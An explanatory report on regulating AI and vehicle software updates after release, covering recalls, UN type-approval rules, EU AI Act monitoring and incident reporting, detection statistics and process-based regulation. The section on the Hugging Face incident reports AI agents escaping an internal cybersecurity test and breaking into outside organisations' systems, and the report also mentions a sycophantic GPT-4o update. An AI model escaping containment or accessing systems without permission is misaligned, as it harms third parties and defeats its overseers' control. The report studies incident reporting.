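NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion to its recall query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. Almost every affected car has the fix, but the public still doesn't know how well it works.

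### When does an update need a recall?

NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had left the other updates out of the recall. Under US law, an update requires a recall if it fixes a safety defect or a failure to meet a federal safety standard, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does. A manufacturer that treats a repair as routine maintenance avoids the formal notice to owners and the quarterly reports to NHTSA.

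NHTSA has closed inquiries into Tesla cars both after a recall and after software updates. Quartz (2026) reports that the agency closed an inquiry into failing power steering in June 2026, after Tesla had recalled about 376,000 cars and fixed them remotely. *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that in April the agency closed another inquiry, into collisions involving a feature that moves a parked car by remote control, because software updates had sufficiently reduced the risk. That inquiry covered nearly 2.6 million vehicles and had linked the feature only to low-speed incidents.

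A third inquiry concerned 695,000 Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly. NHTSA closed it in July 2026, after more than four years, citing the low hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Tesla had issued an update in early 2022. According to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026), reports fell from 300 when the inquiry began to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. A fall this large suggests that the problem became much rarer, although some owners may have stopped complaining.

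The word "recall" fits driverless taxis even less well, because the company that wrote the software often runs the whole fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 of its taxis because they might drive past stopped school buses. It had already updated the cars in November, so the recall mainly put the defect and the fix on the public record. That record was useful because the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software.

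NHTSA can also pressure several companies at once without a recall. In July 2026, its head told self-driving car companies to quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

### UN Regulation 156

Many countries outside the US, including the EU's members, Britain and Japan, use type approval. An authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, adapts this system to software updates. It works as follows:

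1. The manufacturer shows the authority its software update management system, meaning the procedures by which it plans, tests, records and delivers updates. If the procedures are adequate, the authority issues a certificate, valid for up to three years.
2. The manufacturer identifies the software that matters for each approval, such as the approval for braking. It gives this software an identifier, called an RXSWIN, and records which software versions the identifier covers. It also records a hash or similar check for each version. Inspectors can read the identifier from the car.
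3. Before each update, the manufacturer works out which cars should receive it, whether it is compatible with their other software and hardware, and whether it affects safety or anything the authority approved.
4. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The manufacturer then changes the identifier.
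5. The manufacturer delivers the update securely and tells the owner what it will change. If installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

Suppose a manufacturer plans three updates. These are simplified readings of the US and UN rules:

| Update | United States | Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the map | Release it | Record it and release it |
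| Later automatic emergency braking, to reduce false alarms | Release it if the car still meets federal standards | Check it against the approval, and go to the authority first if it affects what was approved |
| A repair for a known braking defect | Release it and file a recall | The same check, along with any national recall duties |

In the second row, a US regulator might learn of a bad decision only from crashes. A European authority has a chance to stop it only if the manufacturer correctly recognises that the change matters. The EU's rules for hiring tools have the same weakness, because the provider is the first to judge whether its own update is substantial. But Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to have an approved procedure for making that judgment and to keep records that an authority can inspect.

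The RXSWIN identifier has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may run slightly different software. Authorities therefore need the records associated with the identifier to find out exactly which versions were in use.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 156 controls how manufacturers manage updates, but it does not establish that a car can drive itself safely. A separate UN regulation on automated driving systems is meant to do that. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but it is not yet law. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the regulation, which has the draft number 185, will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the notice. The Secretary-General received the text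 on 28 July, so this period can't end before late January 2027.

The regulation combines all three families of regulation. It is built around a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The management system is the company's procedure for finding and controlling risks, and S&P Global says it must cover the driving system's whole life. Manufacturers must also test the software in simulations, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after release. A parallel UN text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), has the same parts and is designed for countries that don't use type approval, such as the US.

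Safety cases, reports from the road and audits are supposed to correct one another. Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case, based on 10,000 simulated encounters, that its taxis always stop for school buses. After an update, reports from the road show that some taxis drive past buses parked at an unusual angle. The manufacturer would have to correct the software and also find out why the simulations had missed the problem. An auditor could then check whether the company had improved its testing procedure for the next update. Under the US system, by contrast, a recall can end once the cars are fixed, even if the manufacturer has not corrected its testing procedure.

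This design is untested in practice, and it depends on authorities having enough expertise to question a long technical argument. Auditors may also find it easier to check that a company has a procedure than to check that the procedure works, a well-known problem in other industries with process-based rules.

### One responsible entity in Britain

Several companies may build the parts of a self-driving car, but Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have one "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the carmaker or the software developer. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the entity must then ensure that it still can. The entity would therefore be responsible for an update that made the car worse, even if a supplier had written the code.

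The authorisation must name the features that drive the car. When one is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally not guilty of offences that result from how the car drives, such as running a red light. Users remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must take over when the car signals a valid request to do so.

The law firm CMS's summary, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, explains that insurers compensate victims under a separate, earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Insurers can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government will also be able to order the regulated companies to compensate road users for some breaches.

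The 2018 law gives the owner one duty relevant to updates, which is to install those they know, or should know, are critical to safety. If an accident results from an insured person's failure to do so, the insurer may exclude or limit cover for that person's own injuries. This is reasonable if the car displays a clear warning and installs the update overnight, but it would be harsh if the warning were easy to miss in a list of minor changes.

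Most of the new system is not yet in operation. The 2018 law is in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). Most of Part 5 of the 2024 Act, which covers permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. But the official text still lists the user's immunity as not yet in force, and Wikipedia's article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says the government has postponed full operation from 2026 to late 2027. No court has therefore tested whether naming one entity prevents disputes or only moves them into private contracts between that entity and its suppliers.

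### What carries over to other AI?

Cars are unusually easy to regulate after sale. Each has a unique identification number, so NHTSA could tell in January 2026 that 23,728 Teslas still lacked the Autopilot fix. A serious crash also leaves a damaged car, and often a police report. By contrast, an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects gets only an email, and may never learn that software was involved. If an update makes the tool slightly worse for older applicants, there may be no single event that anyone would think to report.

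The Standing General Order works partly because its trigger is simple. A company has to report a serious crash if the software was on shortly before it, without first deciding whether the software caused it. Some other AI harms could have similar triggers. For example, a hospital might report every severe allergic reaction in a patient whose notes an AI tool had summarised that day. Such triggers would not work for biased hiring or gradually worsening advice, which people usually notice only by comparing many cases.

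AI providers have one advantage over carmakers. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for mileage before it could calculate a crash rate, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count the conversations users have had with each version. Even with an exact count, the company may have little idea how often the chatbot harmed users.

The RXSWIN could be adapted to AI systems more directly. A provider could give an identifier to the parts of a system that the safety assessment covers, keep hashes of those parts, and change the identifier when the assessment no longer applies. Regulators could then check whether a hospital was using the assessed configuration. But a software company that rents its model from another company couldn't compute the model's hash itself, so the host or model provider would have to supply a reliable identifier.

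Britain's single responsible entity would be harder to copy. A company can reasonably answer for a whole authorised car because the car has a fairly definite set of parts and one main job. No single company in the chain behind a hospital's summarising tool can reasonably answer for the whole tool. A law could still direct injured patients to the tool's seller first, but it would also need to give the seller a way to get information and fixes from its suppliers.

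NHTSA's treatment of misuse may be the easiest lesson to apply. The agency did not accept that telling drivers to stay attentive was enough when Autopilot's design encouraged them to relax. The same reasoning would apply to a medical tool whose maker relies on doctors to check every summary, even though the tool is usually right and the doctors are short of time. After an update, the maker should test both how many mistakes the tool makes and whether doctors still notice them.

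## What can monitoring after release detect?

If a hospital's summarising tool begins to omit more drug allergies, the hospital's chances of noticing depend on the kind of monitoring it does.

*Performance measurement* means comparing a sample of a system's outputs with the correct answers. If pharmacists check 200 of the tool's summaries each month against the full records, the hospital can estimate how often the tool omits an allergy and whether the rate is rising. This can reveal a gradual decline that no individual doctor would notice, but someone has to work out the correct answers.

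*Incident reporting* means collecting accounts of particular failures. A doctor might report that a patient reacted badly to a drug after the summary left out an allergy. A single report can reveal a fault too rare to appear in a sample of 200. Incident reports can't show how common the fault is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

In an *inspection*, an authority uses legal powers to demand records, question staff or test the system. An inspector may discover what the provider already knows, for example that nine other hospitals have complained. Inspections require expert staff, and the EU has few. Its unit for evaluating the most capable models had 36 people shortly before its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

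### Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan, actively collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and analyse whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, where one vendor's recalibrated risk scores could make another vendor's alarms worse, both vendors might therefore have to look for the effect. But the monitoring only has to be proportionate to the risk, and Article 72 does not specify how many cases to check or how small a decline the provider should be able to detect.

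Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

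The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

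The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. A routine update could also obscure the cause, so a sensible provider would keep a copy of the version that was running.

The provider often won't know about an incident unless the deployer reports it. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must also stop using the system.

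Breaches of fundamental rights are harder to recognise than deaths. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance treats them as reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and it gives discriminatory recruitment software as one example. A single unfair rejection would not qualify, so reporting such breaches depends on measuring the system's performance.

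Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), describes the reporting duty as the core of the EU's system for monitoring AI after sale. The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the duty's aims. But an incident becomes reportable only once it has caused harm, so early detection will depend more on how seriously providers take Article 72. The reporting duty and Article 72 cover only high-risk systems, so they should have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

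### How long does it take to notice a worse tool?

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that looks for signs of lung cancer on X-rays. The tool has been wrong in 5% of cases, and an update raises this to 7%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of cases it must check is:

n = [(a × √(p(1 − p)) + b × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − p)]²

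Here p is the old error rate and q is the new one. The value of a is 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a test that looks only for a rise. The value of b is 0.842, which corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. With these numbers:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.07 × 0.93)) ÷ 0.02]² ≈ 820

In 820 cases, the hospital would expect 41 errors at the old rate and about 57 at the new one. It would raise the alarm at 52 or more, a number that chance alone would rarely produce at the old rate. If the hospital learns the correct answer in 20 cases a week, it needs about 41 weeks. Twenty such hospitals that pool their results need about two. Large changes are much quicker to detect than small ones:

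| Rise in error rate | Cases needed | One hospital | Twenty hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 8 weeks | Less than a week |
| 5% to 7% | 820 | 41 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 5% to 6% | 3,120 | 3 years | 8 weeks |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the hospital already knows the old error rate exactly and the tool doesn't change again. If the hospital has to measure the old rate too, it needs about 1,740 cases before the update and the same number after it. If the provider updates the tool every month, one hospital will collect only about 87 cases on each version.

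Correct answers also arrive late. Doctors may need six months of follow-up to find out whether a shadow on an X-ray was cancer, so the twenty hospitals would wait 28 weeks rather than two. Adding hospitals can't shorten that delay. The answers may also be incomplete, because patients the tool clears often don't get the further tests that flagged patients do. The hospital will then learn about false alarms sooner than about missed cancers.

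A rise in errors is also harder to detect when it affects only a small group of patients. Suppose the error rate rises to 7% only for people over 80, who make up a tenth of the cases. One hospital would take almost eight years to collect the 820 cases needed from this group, and twenty hospitals would take about five months. If the hospitals looked only at the overall error rate, which would rise from 5% to 5.2%, they would need about 74,000 cases. They therefore have to decide in advance which groups to examine separately, and they will probably miss a rise in errors in a group nobody thought of.

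A hospital would want to test more than once. If it tests a new batch of cases every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would keep the chance for the whole year near 5%, but each test would then need about 1,560 cases. Twenty hospitals together could collect that many in four weeks, whereas one would need a year and a half.

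Pooling data works best when an update reaches every hospital at once. If a new scanner raises the error rate to 7% in one hospital and the other nineteen stay at 5%, the combined rate is only 5.1%. Whoever analyses the data should therefore compare hospitals as well as pool their results, and needs to know which version each hospital was running.

A hospital that doesn't know the correct answers can still get some warning by monitoring the tool's inputs. It can notice within days that its X-rays have become darker or its patients older. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting such changes, monitoring outputs, and finding the causes of poor performance. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and input monitoring would miss a bad update, because updating the tool doesn't change the X-rays.

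### Monitoring medical AI

The FDA has long collected reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Like NHTSA's crash reports, they are limited because they don't show how often people used each device. AI errors can also be harder to recognize than a broken pump, because a wrong suggestion from software can look like a doctor's mistake, especially if the doctor accepted it.

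A survey by ECRI, an American non-profit that works on health care safety, suggests that these errors are hard to recognise. Among 124 respondents, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and can't show how often AI tools fail. The share who were unsure is the most useful figure, because people who can't tell whether an output was wrong are unlikely to report it.

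On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will build a nationwide surveillance system with a group of American hospitals, analyse 12 months of data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so it will not have results soon.

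The pooled data could shorten detection from months to weeks, as in the X-ray example, if enough of the hospitals use the same device. They may not, because Yesil counts more than 1,600 authorised AI devices. Dozens of the participating hospitals might use a common device, while none might use a rare one. ECRI would also have to find out the correct answers in each hospital, which is usually the most expensive part.

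The system could also supply evidence that regulators never had. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that researchers had linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials, and had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Nearly all the others have no earlier measurement of patients' outcomes to compare a new version with.

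ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. If a pharmacist notices on a Friday night that a tool's summaries are omitting allergies, for example, someone on duty needs the authority to switch it off, and someone has to decide later whether it is safe to use again.

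### A study of 480 AI incidents

Outside medicine, the best evidence comes from public collections of AI failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) studied the AI Incident Database, which gathers news stories and other public reports. Of 1,365 incidents, it kept 1,123 that were recent and relevant to governance after release. Removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026.

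A program searched the reports for signs that someone had followed nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks. In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act describes. Among incidents to which Article 73 would apply, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. In 57.5% of all incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, but usually after harm and under outside pressure.

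The organisation's own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456. The researchers rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single improvement.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks because the program judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident was detected. An incident that the organisation found itself was therefore almost certain to score better. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that a company that finds and fixes a fault privately will probably never appear in the database. The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents is therefore not an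 estimate of the share of AI failures that companies miss.

The study shows that the public record seldom contains enough information to judge whether anyone was monitoring a system before it failed. The figures are not evidence that companies broke the law, because the high-risk rules had not taken effect when the incidents happened, and a company may have monitored its system without any journalist mentioning it. The program's ratings have also not yet been compared with those of legal experts.

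### The Hugging Face incident

The most important test of incident reporting so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their cybersecurity skills and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working as agents, able to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the EU's AI Office. It also published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

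Article 73 did not apply, because these were not high-risk systems on sale. The relevant duty was in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days. In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Some US states have since set their own deadlines.

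Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because nobody died or was injured, and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure, breach fundamental rights or seriously harm property. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

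Whichever reading is right, the legal definition depends on the harm that followed, not on what the model did. Two agents could escape from the same test in the same way and, by luck, cause very different harm. If one shuts down a power station's control system, its developer has two days or less to report, if the deadlines for high-risk systems are any guide. If the other only copies some public pages from a website, its developer may not have to report anything.

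OpenAI's other incidents show how much this leaves to the company. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online store of free software, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. According to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, which seems plausible.

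Even when a company detects an incident, it may be slow to report it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

A policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that the law also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. The EU does not currently require outside investigations or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another. Outside investigations would be a clear improvement for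 cases like RubyGems, because investigators with access to the agents' logs might be able to establish what the agents had tried to do.

There could be too many near misses for a small office to read a report on each one. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at the leading developers. One solution would be to require an individual report whenever a model gains access to an outside organisation's computers without permission, and monthly totals for lesser events. As with the trigger for American crash reports, the company would not first have to decide whether anyone had suffered serious harm.

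### The Commission's planned investigations

In October 2026, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

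The Commission had apparently not opened formal investigations by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing the companies' replies but could open investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Legal experts disagree about how far the AI Act applies in these cases. One likely argument is that the models escaped during tests and so fall under Article 2(8), which exempts some research and testing before release. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office would have little power over the kind of incident that has worried governments most.

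The episode shows that inspection can add to what the companies chose to report publicly, because the AI Office decides what to ask. The office could also compare two competitors' answers, which neither company could do.

### Underreporting, privacy, cost and permanent harm

Developers may not report faults because they fear lawsuits, and doctors may not because they would have to admit that they accepted a wrong suggestion. GovAI proposes trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The Commission already makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These measures should help with faults that somebody has noticed. To find the others, authorities need to check a system's outputs at random. They should also avoid treating a high number of reports as proof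 that a product is dangerous, because this would punish the companies that look hardest for faults.

Monitoring can also intrude on privacy. Someone has to read the patient's record to check an allergy summary, and may have to read private conversations to check whether a chatbot gives harmful advice. Hospitals can avoid part of this problem by doing the checking themselves. In the X-ray example, each hospital needs to share only the number of cases checked and the number of errors found each week. Privacy is harder to protect when researchers break the results down by age, sex and ethnicity, because a group in a small hospital may contain only one or two people.

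The burden falls heavily on deployers because they have the records and the staff who can judge them. If a radiologist takes five minutes to check each X-ray, 820 cases take about 68 hours, and a hospital may use dozens of AI tools. The American Hospital Association commented on monitoring on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to 24x7 Magazine, it wants the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. Hospitals have an interest in lighter duties, but the request is reasonable because most hospitals would check too few cases to detect anything if each had to monitor every tool separately. Harvey (2026) similarly argues in *Sharp focus* that monitoring will benefit patients only if someone properly enforces and funds it. Article 72 puts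 the main duty on the provider but does not settle who pays for the hospital's work.

The most serious objection is that monitoring detects harm only after it has begun. In the X-ray example, the update causes about 16 extra errors in the 820 cases needed to detect the change. If twenty hospitals each monitored the tool separately, about 330 extra errors would occur before they all had enough cases, so pooling their cases prevents most of them. But if the correct answers take six months to arrive, the hospitals will have used the worse version on about 11,200 patients, causing about 224 extra errors, before they can detect the change. The provider might then restore the old version within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but some of the patients whose cancer the tool missed would no longer be treatable.

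## When does it work to regulate the developer's process?

Instead of waiting for monitoring to reveal a bad update, a regulator can try to make developers better at catching it before release, by requiring them to look for hazards, set limits in advance and record what they find. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed this approach when scholars had paid it little attention. They divide a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and classify rules by the stage at which they apply. A meat plant could face all three kinds:

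| Kind of rule | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Acting | Use a particular type of refrigerator |
| Performance-based | Results | Sell no meat with more than a set level of *Salmonella* |
| Process-based | Planning | Work out where meat could become contaminated, and write a plan to prevent it |

### From meat plants to chatbots

US meat inspectors traditionally relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore began to require a kind of safety plan called HACCP, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The last column of this table shows how an AI company might apply the same steps to updates of a chatbot:

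| Step | Meat plant | Chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | Bacteria multiply if cooked meat cools slowly | An update makes the chatbot flatter people |
| Find where the company can control them | The cooling room | The decision to release an update |
| Set a limit | A maximum cooling time | The chatbot accepts at most 5% of the false claims in a test |
| Monitor | Log the temperature | Test every new version |
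| Correct failures | Hold the batch and find the cause | Hold the update and find the cause |
| Check the plan itself | Test samples of the meat | Compare the test results with users' complaints |

The company chooses the limits and methods. The USDA doesn't approve the plan beforehand, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and act against a plant whose plan is inadequate.

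OpenAI's staff were concerned about sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. A compulsory plan might have made the company test for it beforehand, but only if someone had listed it as a hazard.

### Which industries suit process rules?

Coglianese and Lazer's answer depends on whether the regulator can measure results cheaply, and on whether companies are alike and their technology is stable:

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
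|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Technology rules | Process rules |

A technology rule works only if the regulator can find one method that suits every company, and a performance rule works only if the regulator can measure the outcome. If it can do neither, the companies probably know more than it does about what could go wrong. Even in a business as narrow as fruit juice, the FDA found that no two processors used the same sources, techniques and facilities.

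AI companies build very different systems and change them often, so a rule that prescribed one training method would soon be out of date. Whether regulators can measure the results instead depends on the harm. A performance rule might work for a summarising tool that omits patients' allergies, because a hospital can count the omissions, even if it takes months. But regulators could not responsibly wait to count how many people a model helps to build biological weapons.

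A company that knows how to reduce a risk may still have no reason to do it. Regulators have to choose whether to make companies plan, make them carry out their plans, or both. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how to use less, but doesn't require them to follow the plan they produce. This can work when the plan also reveals savings, because a company that discovers it is wasting solvent will want to stop. It would work less well for a chatbot that flatters people, since some users give flattering answers a thumbs-up. In such cases the regulator has to require both planning and action, and be able to judge both.

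It is also difficult to decide how detailed a rule should be. If it only requires "appropriate" procedures, an inspector can't easily show that a company has broken it, but if it lists every procedure, companies lose the freedom to adapt. One compromise is to combine a general legal duty with detailed guidance that companies may depart from if they can justify an alternative. The FDA does this for fish processors, and the EU has done something similar for the most capable AI models.

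### Leashes and guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a road already mapped. AI has too many uses, and these change too quickly, for a regulator to map them all. Coglianese and Crum prefer rules that work like a leash, which allows some movement as long as a person keeps hold of it.

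One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable. A hiring model could still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might prevent the developer from checking for this. A process rule would require the developer to look for discrimination from any source and deal with it.

Coglianese and Crum also discuss a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or whether she would cross the car's path, and the human driver was distracted. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is possible, but the missing test is easy to identify after a crash, and a reviewer beforehand might have asked for many other tests first.

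Coglianese and Crum still see a role for fixed rules, which suit known problems with known solutions. A car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes, and a regulator could require chatbots to give the number of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. The developer would still need a process for finding other problems.

They leave regulators with several decisions, including which AI systems to regulate in this way. They start by asking whether a person doing the same task would face regulation and, if not, whether the AI adds a new risk. They also think a developer with a poor record should face stricter duties, such as more frequent monitoring or approval of its plan. They don't specify which updates should make a developer revise its plan. A US government memorandum under President Biden gave one possible answer. It required federal agencies to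 test their AI systems in real conditions at least once a year and after significant modifications. President Trump has since rescinded the executive order behind it.

### Do planning laws reduce pollution?

The best evidence on process rules comes from factories. In the 1990s, fourteen US states adopted laws that required companies to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) uses several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants subject to these laws with plants that were not. This comparison can separate the effect of the laws from nationwide trends, which would affect both groups.

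Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. According to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), Bennear found a reduction of about 30%, but the difference between the two groups disappeared once the laws had been in place for six years.

There are two possible explanations for this. Companies may have made the cheap improvements first and then treated the plan as a routine form. Or the plants in other states may have caught up, in which case the laws made the improvement happen sooner and no one got worse. The second explanation is much more favorable to process rules. Either way, a regulator shouldn't assume that a planning duty will keep producing gains by itself. AI could differ from factories because new versions bring new hazards,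 so companies might keep finding problems that are cheap to fix when they plan, but no study has tested this yet.

The pollution data are also flawed because companies report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a certain quantity. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 no longer has to report, so its recorded releases fall to zero although its real ones have barely changed. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research that included Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller (2004) estimate that this effect could account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. It would distort Bennear's comparison only if the planning laws pushed more plants below the threshold.

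AI laws also set thresholds, such as for the computing power used in training or the severity of an incident. If companies respond by staying just below them, the official figures will improve by more than safety does. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* makes the related point that closer monitoring could raise or lower the pollution that companies report, depending on whether the regulator can verify the figures.

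### What happened in the food plants?

After the USDA introduced HACCP, the share of meat samples with *Salmonella* fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures only compare the years before and after the change, so other causes could have contributed.

Some of the other evidence is weaker still. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before the first federal rule on managing chemical processes, which dates from 1992. Massachusetts reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many neighbouring states without comparable laws also did better than the national average.

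The FDA could visit each fish processor only once a year and look at one type of product. About half the time, the plant wasn't making that product during the visit, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

The USDA had far more staff, with inspectors at every meat plant. But the inspectors had learned to examine carcasses, and most could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Two of the largest inspection offices estimated that they might need five more years to review all their plants' plans. When the USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the company had not fully analysed its hazards.

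Contamination seems to have fallen even though many plans were incomplete. One reason may be that the USDA also tested meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so a plant could not satisfy the agency with documents alone. Another may be that food companies lose customers when their products make people ill, which gives them their own reason to make a plan work. An incomplete plan may also be better than none.

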